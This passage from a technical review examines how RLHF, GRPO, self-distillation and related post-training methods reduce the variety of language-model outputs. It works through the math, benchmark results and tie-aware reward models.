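Among answers with the same real usefulness, the second factor is constant, so the policy is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose α equals β, so the power is 2, and the reference model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The third joke drops from one answer in ten to one in fifty. As the power grows, the policy gets closer to always telling the first joke.

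The team's estimate of α from human ratings, 0.57, is per token, while the formula uses a value for whole responses. At 100 tokens, the matching α is about 0.006. With β = 0.05, the power is 1.1, which would raise the first joke's share only from 0.60 to 0.63. Inserting 0.57 directly would incorrectly give a power of 12.4 and raise the first joke's share to 99.98%.

A power of 1.1 may still be harmful, because long responses differ much more in probability than these three jokes do. Paired HelpSteer responses typically differ by 60 nats over 100 tokens. With the matching α, that difference gives a score gap of 0.34, which multiplies the odds by about 900 at β = 0.05.

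The estimate differs from RLHF in two more ways. It describes human ratings rather than a reward model's scores, and it uses the probabilities of untuned base models, while the reference model in RLHF has usually had some training in following instructions. The formula is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured the exponent for an actual RLHF run.

### Why equal scores leave the answers uneven

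When two answers have the same score, the exponential factor is 1, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them regardless of the penalty strength β. If the reference model answers "blue" 40% of the time and "indigo" 2%, a policy trained with a perfect reward model would learn to stop giving wrong answers but would still answer "blue" 20 times as often as "indigo".

At β = 0.05, "indigo" would have to score 0.15 higher than "blue" (0.05 × ln 20) for the two colors to come out equally often. Equal scores lead to equally frequent answers only if the reference model already produced those answers equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a training method that adds a bonus of this kind to rare good answers.

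They count equal rewards among the common settings that lead to collapse by design, which seems a bit strong. With equal rewards, the solution neither adds to nor reduces the reference model's variety among correct answers, so the policy is narrow only if the reference model was already narrow.

Xiao and colleagues make a related argument about questions of taste, where the policy's answers are meant to match people's preferences. If the reward model is exact and there is no penalty, the best policy gives the majority's preferred response every time, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

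With a penalty and β = 1, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, but 70% of people prefer tea. The odds for coffee are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, so the trained policy suggests coffee 79% of the time. The policy favors the drink that most people like less, even though the reward model represents their preferences exactly. At β = 1, the policy matches people's preferences only if the reference model gives coffee and tea equal probability.

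When the reference model's probabilities are close to 0% and 100%, ordinary differences in score barely change them. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the resulting disregard of minority preferences. To see how common such extremes are, they sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, an older open model, and compared each pair's probabilities. In most pairs, one response had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect the cause is length, because each additional token lowers a text's probability.

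That experiment compares exact texts rather than answers. There are thousands of ways to recommend coffee, and the chance that a model suggests coffee is the combined probability of all of them. A model could suggest coffee and tea equally often even if individual responses differ a millionfold in probability. So the experiment doesn't show how strongly reference models favor some answers over others, which is what matters for variety.

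### Is the form of the penalty to blame?

A common explanation for lost variety is that RLHF uses the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses, rather than the "forward" version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's. Textbooks call the reverse version mode-seeking, meaning it settles on one peak of a distribution, and the forward version mass-covering.

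GX-Chen and colleagues show that this account is incomplete. The textbook behavior appears when the fitted distribution has a restricted shape. For example, if a single bell curve must fit a target with two peaks, minimizing the reverse divergence puts it on one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence stretches it over both. But a language model can give high probability to many separate answers, so minimizing either divergence can reproduce both peaks.

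As the derivation above shows, RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence from G, which combines the reference model with the scores, and not from the reference model alone. If G has one peak, a policy that matches it perfectly has one peak too.

Switching to a forward penalty changes the solution to

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal scores again preserve the reference model's ratio. Unequal scores have a milder effect. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with β at 0.05, a gap of 0.1 gives odds of 4.2 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. A gap of 1 gives 40 to 1 instead of 500 million to 1.

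GX-Chen and colleagues say that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. This example suggests that the type matters quite a lot for large gaps, although β isn't strictly comparable between the two penalties. Still, 40 to 1 is a heavy loss of variety. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias remains under a family of alternative divergences.

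*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL penalties keep the probability of every answer the reference model could give above zero. The paper describes this as preventing collapse, but the result is consistent with the loss of variety described here, because an answer with a probability of two in a billion still meets the condition.

### Collapse during training

Training may also fail to reach the solution. The algorithms used in practice sample answers from the policy and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Two of the best-known are REINFORCE, which dates from the early 1990s, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

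Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyze a simple case in which several equally good answers each earn a reward of 1 and one bad answer earns 0. They prove that without a KL penalty, both algorithms eventually settle on a single good answer. The proof covers the limit of endless training and gives no estimate of how soon this happens.

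An equation from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, explains much of the effect. In an idealized version of training without sampling noise, the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but if the policy gives one more often, training reinforces that one more often.

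Suppose a policy answers "blue" 50% of the time, "indigo" 10%, and a wrong color 40%. Both correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Solving the equation gives these probabilities as accuracy improves.

| Correct answers | Blue | Indigo | Ratio of blue to indigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 90% | 82% | 8% | 11 |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 33 |

"Indigo" becomes rarer even though it earned the full reward every time it appeared.

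Sinha and colleagues' own equation doesn't support their claim that collapse is inevitable, whether or not rewards are equal and whether or not there is a KL penalty. If every answer the policy gives earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratios stop changing. "Blue" gains on "indigo" only while the policy still gives worse answers, which lower the average reward. A KL penalty also changes the objective by adding a pull back toward the reference model. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep the ratios they started with, which agrees with the solution above.

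Sampling noise can still reduce variety after the wrong answers are gone. In its simplest form, REINFORCE makes each correct answer it samples a little more likely. These changes cancel on average, but the probabilities still drift randomly, and an answer that becomes rare by chance is rarely sampled again and reinforced. In Dang and colleagues' version of GRPO, a group of sampled answers with equal scores causes no update, so this drift slows as wrong answers become rare.

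*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a KL penalty, this kind of training still moves a policy away from an even spread, on average, after all its answers are correct. The paper tests this on a very small language model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. Every valid route earned the same reward. After the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, the number of different routes it produced in 100 attempts kept falling, until it gave only one route for each pair of endpoints. With a KL penalty, the routes stayed varied, but the model did not reach full accuracy on those problems.

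An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that a policy's initial behavior can decide which of two equally rewarded answers it ends up choosing. On a grid, two destinations had the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness.

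In practice, a KL penalty may be too weak to prevent this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of several runs, with β between 0.001 and 0.03, the model ended up outputting only one of the two numbers. Usually it was 1, which the model favored before training, but not always. The theoretical solution doesn't explain the runs that ended on 2, because with equal rewards it never makes the less likely answer the favorite. These runs probably drifted through chance differences in sampling. At β = 0.01, going from an even split to a single number adds only 0.007 points to the penalty, too little to correct much of that drift.

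### Dividing by the spread of the scores

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division removes the size of the gaps between scores, so the two groups of scores below get identical advantages.

| | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close scores | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Spread-out scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
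| Advantage in either group | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

In the first group, a judge would prefer the top answer to the bottom one 51% of the time, and in the second group 95% of the time. Training pushes equally hard in both cases. The KL penalty isn't divided, so for the first group the division has the same effect as cutting β from 0.05 to about 0.0006. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

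This method gives answers full-sized advantages even when their scores nearly tie, and zero advantage only when the scores tie exactly. A reward model with continuous scores almost never produces an exact tie, so reducing its score gaps from 0.5 to 0.01 would help little.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores because it gives some questions more weight than others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) extends the criticism to learned reward models by treating each score as real quality plus noise. When the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and the division magnifies it.

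The paper tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With ordinary GRPO, removing the division raised the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, from 2.08 to 2.28. When the reward included a bonus for being different, removing it raised the average from 3.35 to 5.49. Answer quality also improved with ordinary GRPO, where the win rate on one standard comparison rose from 49% to 53%. But the model had averaged 5.28 distinct answers before this training, so the division accounts for only a small part of the variety lost with ordinary GRPO. On math problems with rewards of 0 or 1, removing the division made little difference.

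Similar problems have occurred in other kinds of training. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that tiny score differences led to exaggerated updates in image generation. In *AlphaBet* (2026), where a language model learned to forecast events, the division made the model's stated probabilities too extreme without significantly changing how often it picked the right outcome.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) looks at recommendations, where 40 people might each name items they would want. An item named by one person can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40, a 40-fold distortion that the paper calls a worst case. One training run with such rewards went badly wrong, but another worked well once the team controlled the length of the lists. The division is therefore risky for near-ties, but not always harmful.

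### Best-of-N selection

The size of the gaps doesn't affect best-of-N selection. With the same near-ideal rainbow scores and a reference model that gives all seven colors equally often, a user who gets the best of 16 drafts sees "blue" whenever at least one draft says "blue". This happens 92% of the time, compared with 75% under RLHF at β = 0.05. Shrinking the gaps between good answers helps in RLHF but makes no difference here unless the scores tie exactly and the system picks among the tied drafts at random.

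However, selection can only choose among the model's N drafts, so it can make an answer at most N times as common. If "indigo" had the highest score but a probability of 2%, it would appear 28% of the time with 16 drafts. With RLHF at β = 0.05, a lead of 1 point over every other answer would raise the probability of "indigo" from 2% to nearly 100%.

Selection also leaves the language model unchanged, so a developer can get the variety back by using fewer drafts. With two drafts instead of 16, "blue" would appear 27% of the time.

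## How much of the lost variety is due to reward models?

Reward models can remove a lot of variety, but so can training without one. In the open models that researchers have tested after each stage of training, the biggest loss came while the model learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preference data. No published study seems to have measured how much of the later loss comes from the reward model's faulty scores and how much from the training objective.

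### How to measure variety

An early careful test came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They taught LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers, and then trained it further with RLHF at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts they sampled 16 summaries and measured variety in three ways:

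- Distinct phrases: how many different words and short phrases the summaries contain, with a correction for length.
- Embedding distance: a separate model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The score is one minus the average similarity between summaries.
- Contradiction: how often another model judges that one summary contradicts a second, rather than implying it.

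After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much less varied than after supervised fine-tuning alone. By some measures, summaries of different posts also became more alike. RLHF did help the model perform better on kinds of text it hadn't trained on. The comparison starts from the supervised model, so it leaves out any variety lost before RLHF.

Counting phrases can make a rewording look like a new answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers instead. Two responses are treated as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The team labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts ten samples for each prompt into groups, and the number of groups is the "distinct" score. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of held-out pairs according to the main text,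 but 71% according to the appendix, so the scores are approximate.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, most of them from real ChatGPT conversations. The team tested twenty chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, including these seven.

| Model | Distinct answers in 10 samples | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
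| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Utility combines variety with quality. Each new answer scores from 1 to 10 for quality, and a repeat scores nothing. Later answers count for less, because the formula assumes an 80% chance after each answer that the user will ask for another. A model that gave one flawless answer ten times would score 2.24, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.36 is barely better. Llama 3.2 1B has the most variety in the table but low utility, because many of its answers are poor.

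The quality ratings come from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the reward models that gave unequal scores to answers people had called a tie. Utility may therefore undervalue some good but unusual answers.

Eight of the paper's authors also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers as a group varied more than those of most of the models. When asked to name one winner of the Fields Medal, the eight gave seven different names. In five published samples, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. The team points out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would also repeat themselves. A group is still the fairer comparison for a chatbot, because a chatbot answers a whole population.

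Larger models were mostly less varied than smaller ones in the same family, though Llama 3.1 405B was more varied than Llama 3.3 70B. All twenty models had been trained as assistants, so the benchmark can't show which part of that training reduced their variety.

### The Hivemind study

Besides the human ratings described earlier, *Artificial Hivemind* includes a large study of models' outputs. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models, and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

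For comparison, the team also measured the similarity between answers to different prompts, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is too easy to beat. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen are about different topics, so any two sensible answers to one prompt will look similar by comparison.

The paper's own baseline uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7. The share with a similarity above 0.8 was 20% when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 32% when a clustering algorithm did.

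Those percentages count single pairs, while the 79% counts averages over many pairs, so they aren't comparable. The closest comparable figure is from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, where 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas. So the repetition is real, but much of the apparent gap came from the weak baseline.

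The two teams also disagree about the study's best-known example, "Write a metaphor involving time". The original text described the answers as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 of the original answers and found rivers in 90% and weaving in only 3%, with the rest scattered over many rarer images. This distribution is arguably more repetitive than two clusters, but alternatives do turn up.

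Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human group might favor that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper. They now describe "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection and say that answers to different prompts are not a matched baseline. Their original conclusion called for solutions in training, but they now treat changes to training and sampling as parts of a broader remedy. Neither version can show what reward models contributed, because the study doesn't compare the same model before and after preference training.

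### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Some developers release a copy of their model after every stage of training, which allows a more direct test. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) had each copy of Tulu 3 70B continue poems. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested two versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, code and stories. The "Think" version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Both papers measured variety by embedding distance. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

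| Stage completed | Tulu 3 70B | Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 62% | 38% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 24% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 34% | 38% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in variety for all three models. Preference training then removed about half of the variety Tulu still had and over a third of what Olmo Instruct still had. It removed little from Olmo Think, probably because so little remained.

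The two Olmo versions went through the same stages with different data. Think's supervised examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the supervised version of Think and then learned from a broader mix of sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. Training on narrow examples can evidently reduce variety as a biased reward model would, because the policy learns from only one kind of good answer.

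Reward models may be indirectly responsible for some of the variety lost in supervised training. Instruct's examples included text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If RLHF had made those models' answers less varied, Olmo could have learned the same narrowness from their text without a reward model of its own. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this.

The narrowing affected content much more than wording. On story prompts, Olmo Think's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

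None of the stages in the table relied on a separate reward model for its training signal. Direct Preference Optimization doesn't need one, and the reinforcement learning used automatic checks of correctness. The figures therefore show how preference data and the pairwise loss can affect variety, but not what a separate reward model adds.

Training hard against a reward model can evidently reduce variety as much as supervised fine-tuning does. The clearest evidence is the GRPO experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the previous section. After training on a learned reward, the model lost 61% of its distinct answers on NoveltyBench, even though it had already been through supervised and preference training.

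Even this 61% isn't all due to the reward model, because the objective can narrow a policy even when the scores are perfect. To separate the two effects, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same algorithm and the same β, using the reward model's scores for one copy and corrected scores, equal for equally good answers, for the other. The difference in variety between the copies would be the reward model's share.

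### Losing variety without a reward model

Karouzos and colleagues also tested six Olmo models trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning with automatic checks, without the supervised and preference stages. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they improved less. They solved 50–61% of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

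The 93% covers wrong answers as well as right ones, on many tasks that the training didn't target. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) covers only correct answers to the kinds of problem used in training. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with several solutions each, such as coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. Every correct answer earns the same reward.

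They measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions:

variety = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is each solution's share of the correct answers. A policy that named all seven colors of the rainbow equally often would score 0.86. The policy from the previous section that says "blue" 75% of the time would score 0.41, and one that always says "blue" would score zero. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a policy can't raise its score just by being right more often.

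The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on each of the five kinds of problem. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of Python test problems (out of 128) that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22. The rewards contained no error, because the checker gave every correct solution the same score. The team attributes the loss of variety to the feedback loop described in the previous section.

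The same pattern appears in much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, made eight attempts at each of 128 coloring problems and got all 1,024 right, but averaged only 1.16 different colorings per problem. In a separate test with 512 attempts per problem, it still missed many known solutions. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the model's training to determine which stage is responsible.

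Self-distillation, a newer method, can narrow a policy even further. A model attempts a question several times, and a checker picks out the correct attempts. A copy of the model, the teacher, then gets one of these as a demonstration and gives feedback on every token of the other attempts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares self-distillation with GRPO on science questions. The table shows the results for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, averaged over four subjects.

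| Method | Correct on a single try | Solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation made single answers more reliable, but extra tries raised its score by only 6 points, compared with 22 for GRPO. Its later tries mostly repeated its earlier ones.

The team derived the policy that self-distillation aims for when the teacher stays fixed and there is a KL penalty. For two correct answers A and B:

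π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((s(A) − s(B)) / (1 + β))

π₀ is the model before training, and s is how much an average demonstration raises the teacher's log-probability of an answer. With equal scores, RLHF's solution keeps the original ratio. Here the ratio changes unless the demonstrations support both answers equally, and they usually resemble the common answer, since that is where most of them come from. Suppose "blue" is 20 times as likely as "indigo" and the demonstrations favor it by one nat. At β = 0.05, the target policy says "blue" 52 times as often.

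In an experiment on finding paths through a network, the trained models still produced few kinds of route even when the correct demonstrations they were given were more varied.

Their results also show that a model's uncertainty about the next token, a popular shortcut for measuring variety, can be a misleading measure. On the science questions, the self-distilled models were more uncertain than the GRPO models but produced less useful variety. An earlier paper, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, likewise found that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level variety and the variety of whole outputs differently.

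### Is the variety lost or merged?

A fall in measured variety isn't always a loss to users. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that most of the fall comes from dropping bad answers and combining good ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested yes-or-no questions. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly gave one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and mostly gave both.

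Lake and colleagues sampled five base-model answers to each of 50 other open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how helpful each answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. The researchers found little sign that training had suppressed useful information.

Lake and colleagues' title uses two terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers, over many samples, vary as a given population's answers would. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single response. The researchers think training replaces the first kind with the second.

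This explanation fits advice and contested questions well, because one full answer there is often more useful than five partial ones. It fits poorly when the user wants one thing. One joke about coffee can't include all the others, and a user who asks for one Fields medalist doesn't want a list. Some models offer lists anyway. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 132 responses offered several metaphors, and most of those responses came from 5 of the 15 models.

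The base model was also a weak baseline because it received each question with no examples of how to respond. Its answers to the contested questions averaged 2.2 out of 5 for helpfulness. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its answers averaged 4.0 and overlapped less with one another than the chat model's did (0.23 against 0.36 on a measure of shared words). This suggests that a model can be fairly helpful without becoming as uniform as Llama 2 Chat. But the chat answers were twice as long, and longer texts tend to share more words.

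Karouzos and colleagues replied by testing how much variety is lost only because wrong answers are removed. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all outputs and then among the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, variety among correct answers wouldn't have fallen.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
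| Math (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

They conclude that both sides are partly right, to degrees that depend on the task. Nearly all of the lost variety on HumanEval was errors, while most of it on IFEval was real narrowing.

Stories are a harder case for the merging account. Karouzos and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different texts a set contains. For 16 stories, the score fell from 6.9 with the base model to about 2.6 with either trained version. A language-model judge preferred the trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time, so training clearly improved them, but that improvement doesn't replace the plots the model stopped writing.

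### Erased or only suppressed?

If the missing answers are still in the model, a different prompt might bring them out. Zhang, Yu and colleagues developed verbalized sampling to do this. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

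The team tested this on several commercial and open models, with a simpler method that asks for five answers without probabilities as a control. The scores are average embedding distances, as percentages.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

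Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of ordinary prompting. Most of that gain came from asking for several answers at once. Asking for their probabilities as well added less, from about a tenth of the gain for jokes to two-fifths for stories. The probabilities made a bigger difference to human ratings of poems and stories, which improved only slightly with a plain list. For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the improvement in ratings.

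The effect is clearest when the valid answers form a closed list. When the team asked the model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. When they asked for states with probabilities, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That distribution is far more varied, but it still favors well-known states over equally valid ones, as a base model would.

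The Tulu experiment gives the best evidence of what happened to the missing variety. Under ordinary prompting, the poems' variety score fell from 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8 after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 at both stages. After preference training, the score with verbalized sampling was 66.8% of the base model's, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting. This suggests that preference training mostly suppressed the missing variety, since a different prompt could still bring it out.

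The remaining third of the lost variety is harder to interpret. Supervised fine-tuning may have removed it, or it may never have been useful, since base models often give off-task answers and these increase the variety measured by embedding distance.

Other ways of asking have mixed results. In NoveltyBench, the most effective was to keep asking for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the conversation. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of the eight human authors. A standing instruction to give each user a novel answer barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for a startling or less obvious metaphor cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

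These results count against Karouzos and colleagues' claim that a change at the time of use can't fix the problem alone. Their evidence was that switching off Think's written reasoning didn't restore any variety and made many answers worse. That rules out one remedy, but they didn't try asking for several answers.

Such prompts provide limited evidence. A model that writes five jokes in a row has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. Its success shows that it can still produce other jokes, but not that it would ever produce them for a user who asks for only one, as most users do.

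More training can make it hard to get the alternative answers from a model, even by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, for example one that favors the individual and one that favors the group. The training always rewarded the same side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. As training went on, they also became worse at following instructions to answer from the other side.

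When the models failed to choose the other view in a multiple-choice test, it was mostly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed it, not because they refused. Some of them could still argue for that view in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognize which answer matched which view. That restored much of their ability to take the other side on request, while their default answers mostly stayed the same.

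Much of the ability was therefore recoverable, even after training far more one-sided than training on ordinary preference data. The damage also appeared with RLHF, Direct Preference Optimization, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers alone, so it wasn't specific to reward models.

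## Can a reward model be taught to recognize ties?

Policies lose some of their variety in training because reward models give equally good answers unequal scores. A reward model that recognized ties could prevent that part of the loss, and researchers have tried several ways to build one. All of these models score one answer at a time, so at best they give equally good answers equal scores. A policy trained with equal scores for "blue" and "indigo" keeps the reference model's bias toward "blue".

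### Letting judges call a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a judge who sees no difference. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added one in 1967, on the idea that judges can't perceive a difference below some threshold. In their model, λ is an answer's strength (e raised to its score), and ν is a number above 1 that sets how readily judges call ties:

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + ν · λ_B)

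P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · λ_A · λ_B / ((λ_A + ν · λ_B) · (λ_B + ν · λ_A))

Roger Davidson proposed another version in 1970. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning, and ν can be any positive number:

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν · √(λ_A · λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν · √(λ_A · λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν · √(λ_A · λ_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the chance of a tie is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1) under Rao and Kupper's model and ν / (ν + 1) under Davidson's. Chen and colleagues assume that such answers tie half the time, which makes ν 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1 in Davidson's. In both models, a tie becomes less likely as the scores move apart.

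| Score gap | Chance of a tie, Rao-Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 3 | 11% | 30% |
| 5 | 2% | 14% |

ν is mostly a guess about how readily judges declare ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses Rao and Kupper's model with ν at about 1.65, so equal answers tie only 24% of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on scoring generated video, sets the corresponding parameter to 5, which raises the tie rate to 67%.

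A tie label helps because even a single one gives the reward model a definite target, which is a score gap of zero. When the only label is a single vote for a winner, training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* makes a different argument for the tie option. When judges who see a tie must pick a winner and do so at random, the estimated Bradley-Terry gaps are too small. With ν at 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77, and the shrinkage never exceeds 0.51. But this distortion disappears when the true gap is zero. For equal answers, the tie option helps instead because fewer votes are needed and annotators don't have to pick a winner by habit.

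Changing the formula without collecting tie labels could make the problem worse. When a pair has a declared winner, Rao and Kupper's model gives that outcome a probability of σ(gap − ln ν), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with ln ν subtracted from the score gap. With ν at 3, the size of the gradient on the gap between two equally scored answers rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the answers were equally good and the labeler picked one arbitrarily, training drives their scores apart faster than it would under Bradley-Terry.

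### Results with tie-aware training

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test, using translations. They defined a tied pair as the two translations closest in quality out of 32. They built both tie-aware models into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which a response's reward is β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model. The table shows reward gaps on held-out pairs at β = 0.1, with the spread given as the standard deviation. On tied pairs, the average gap was close to zero.

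| Training method and data | Spread of gaps on tied pairs | Average gap on clear pairs | Spread ÷ average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 13.2 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

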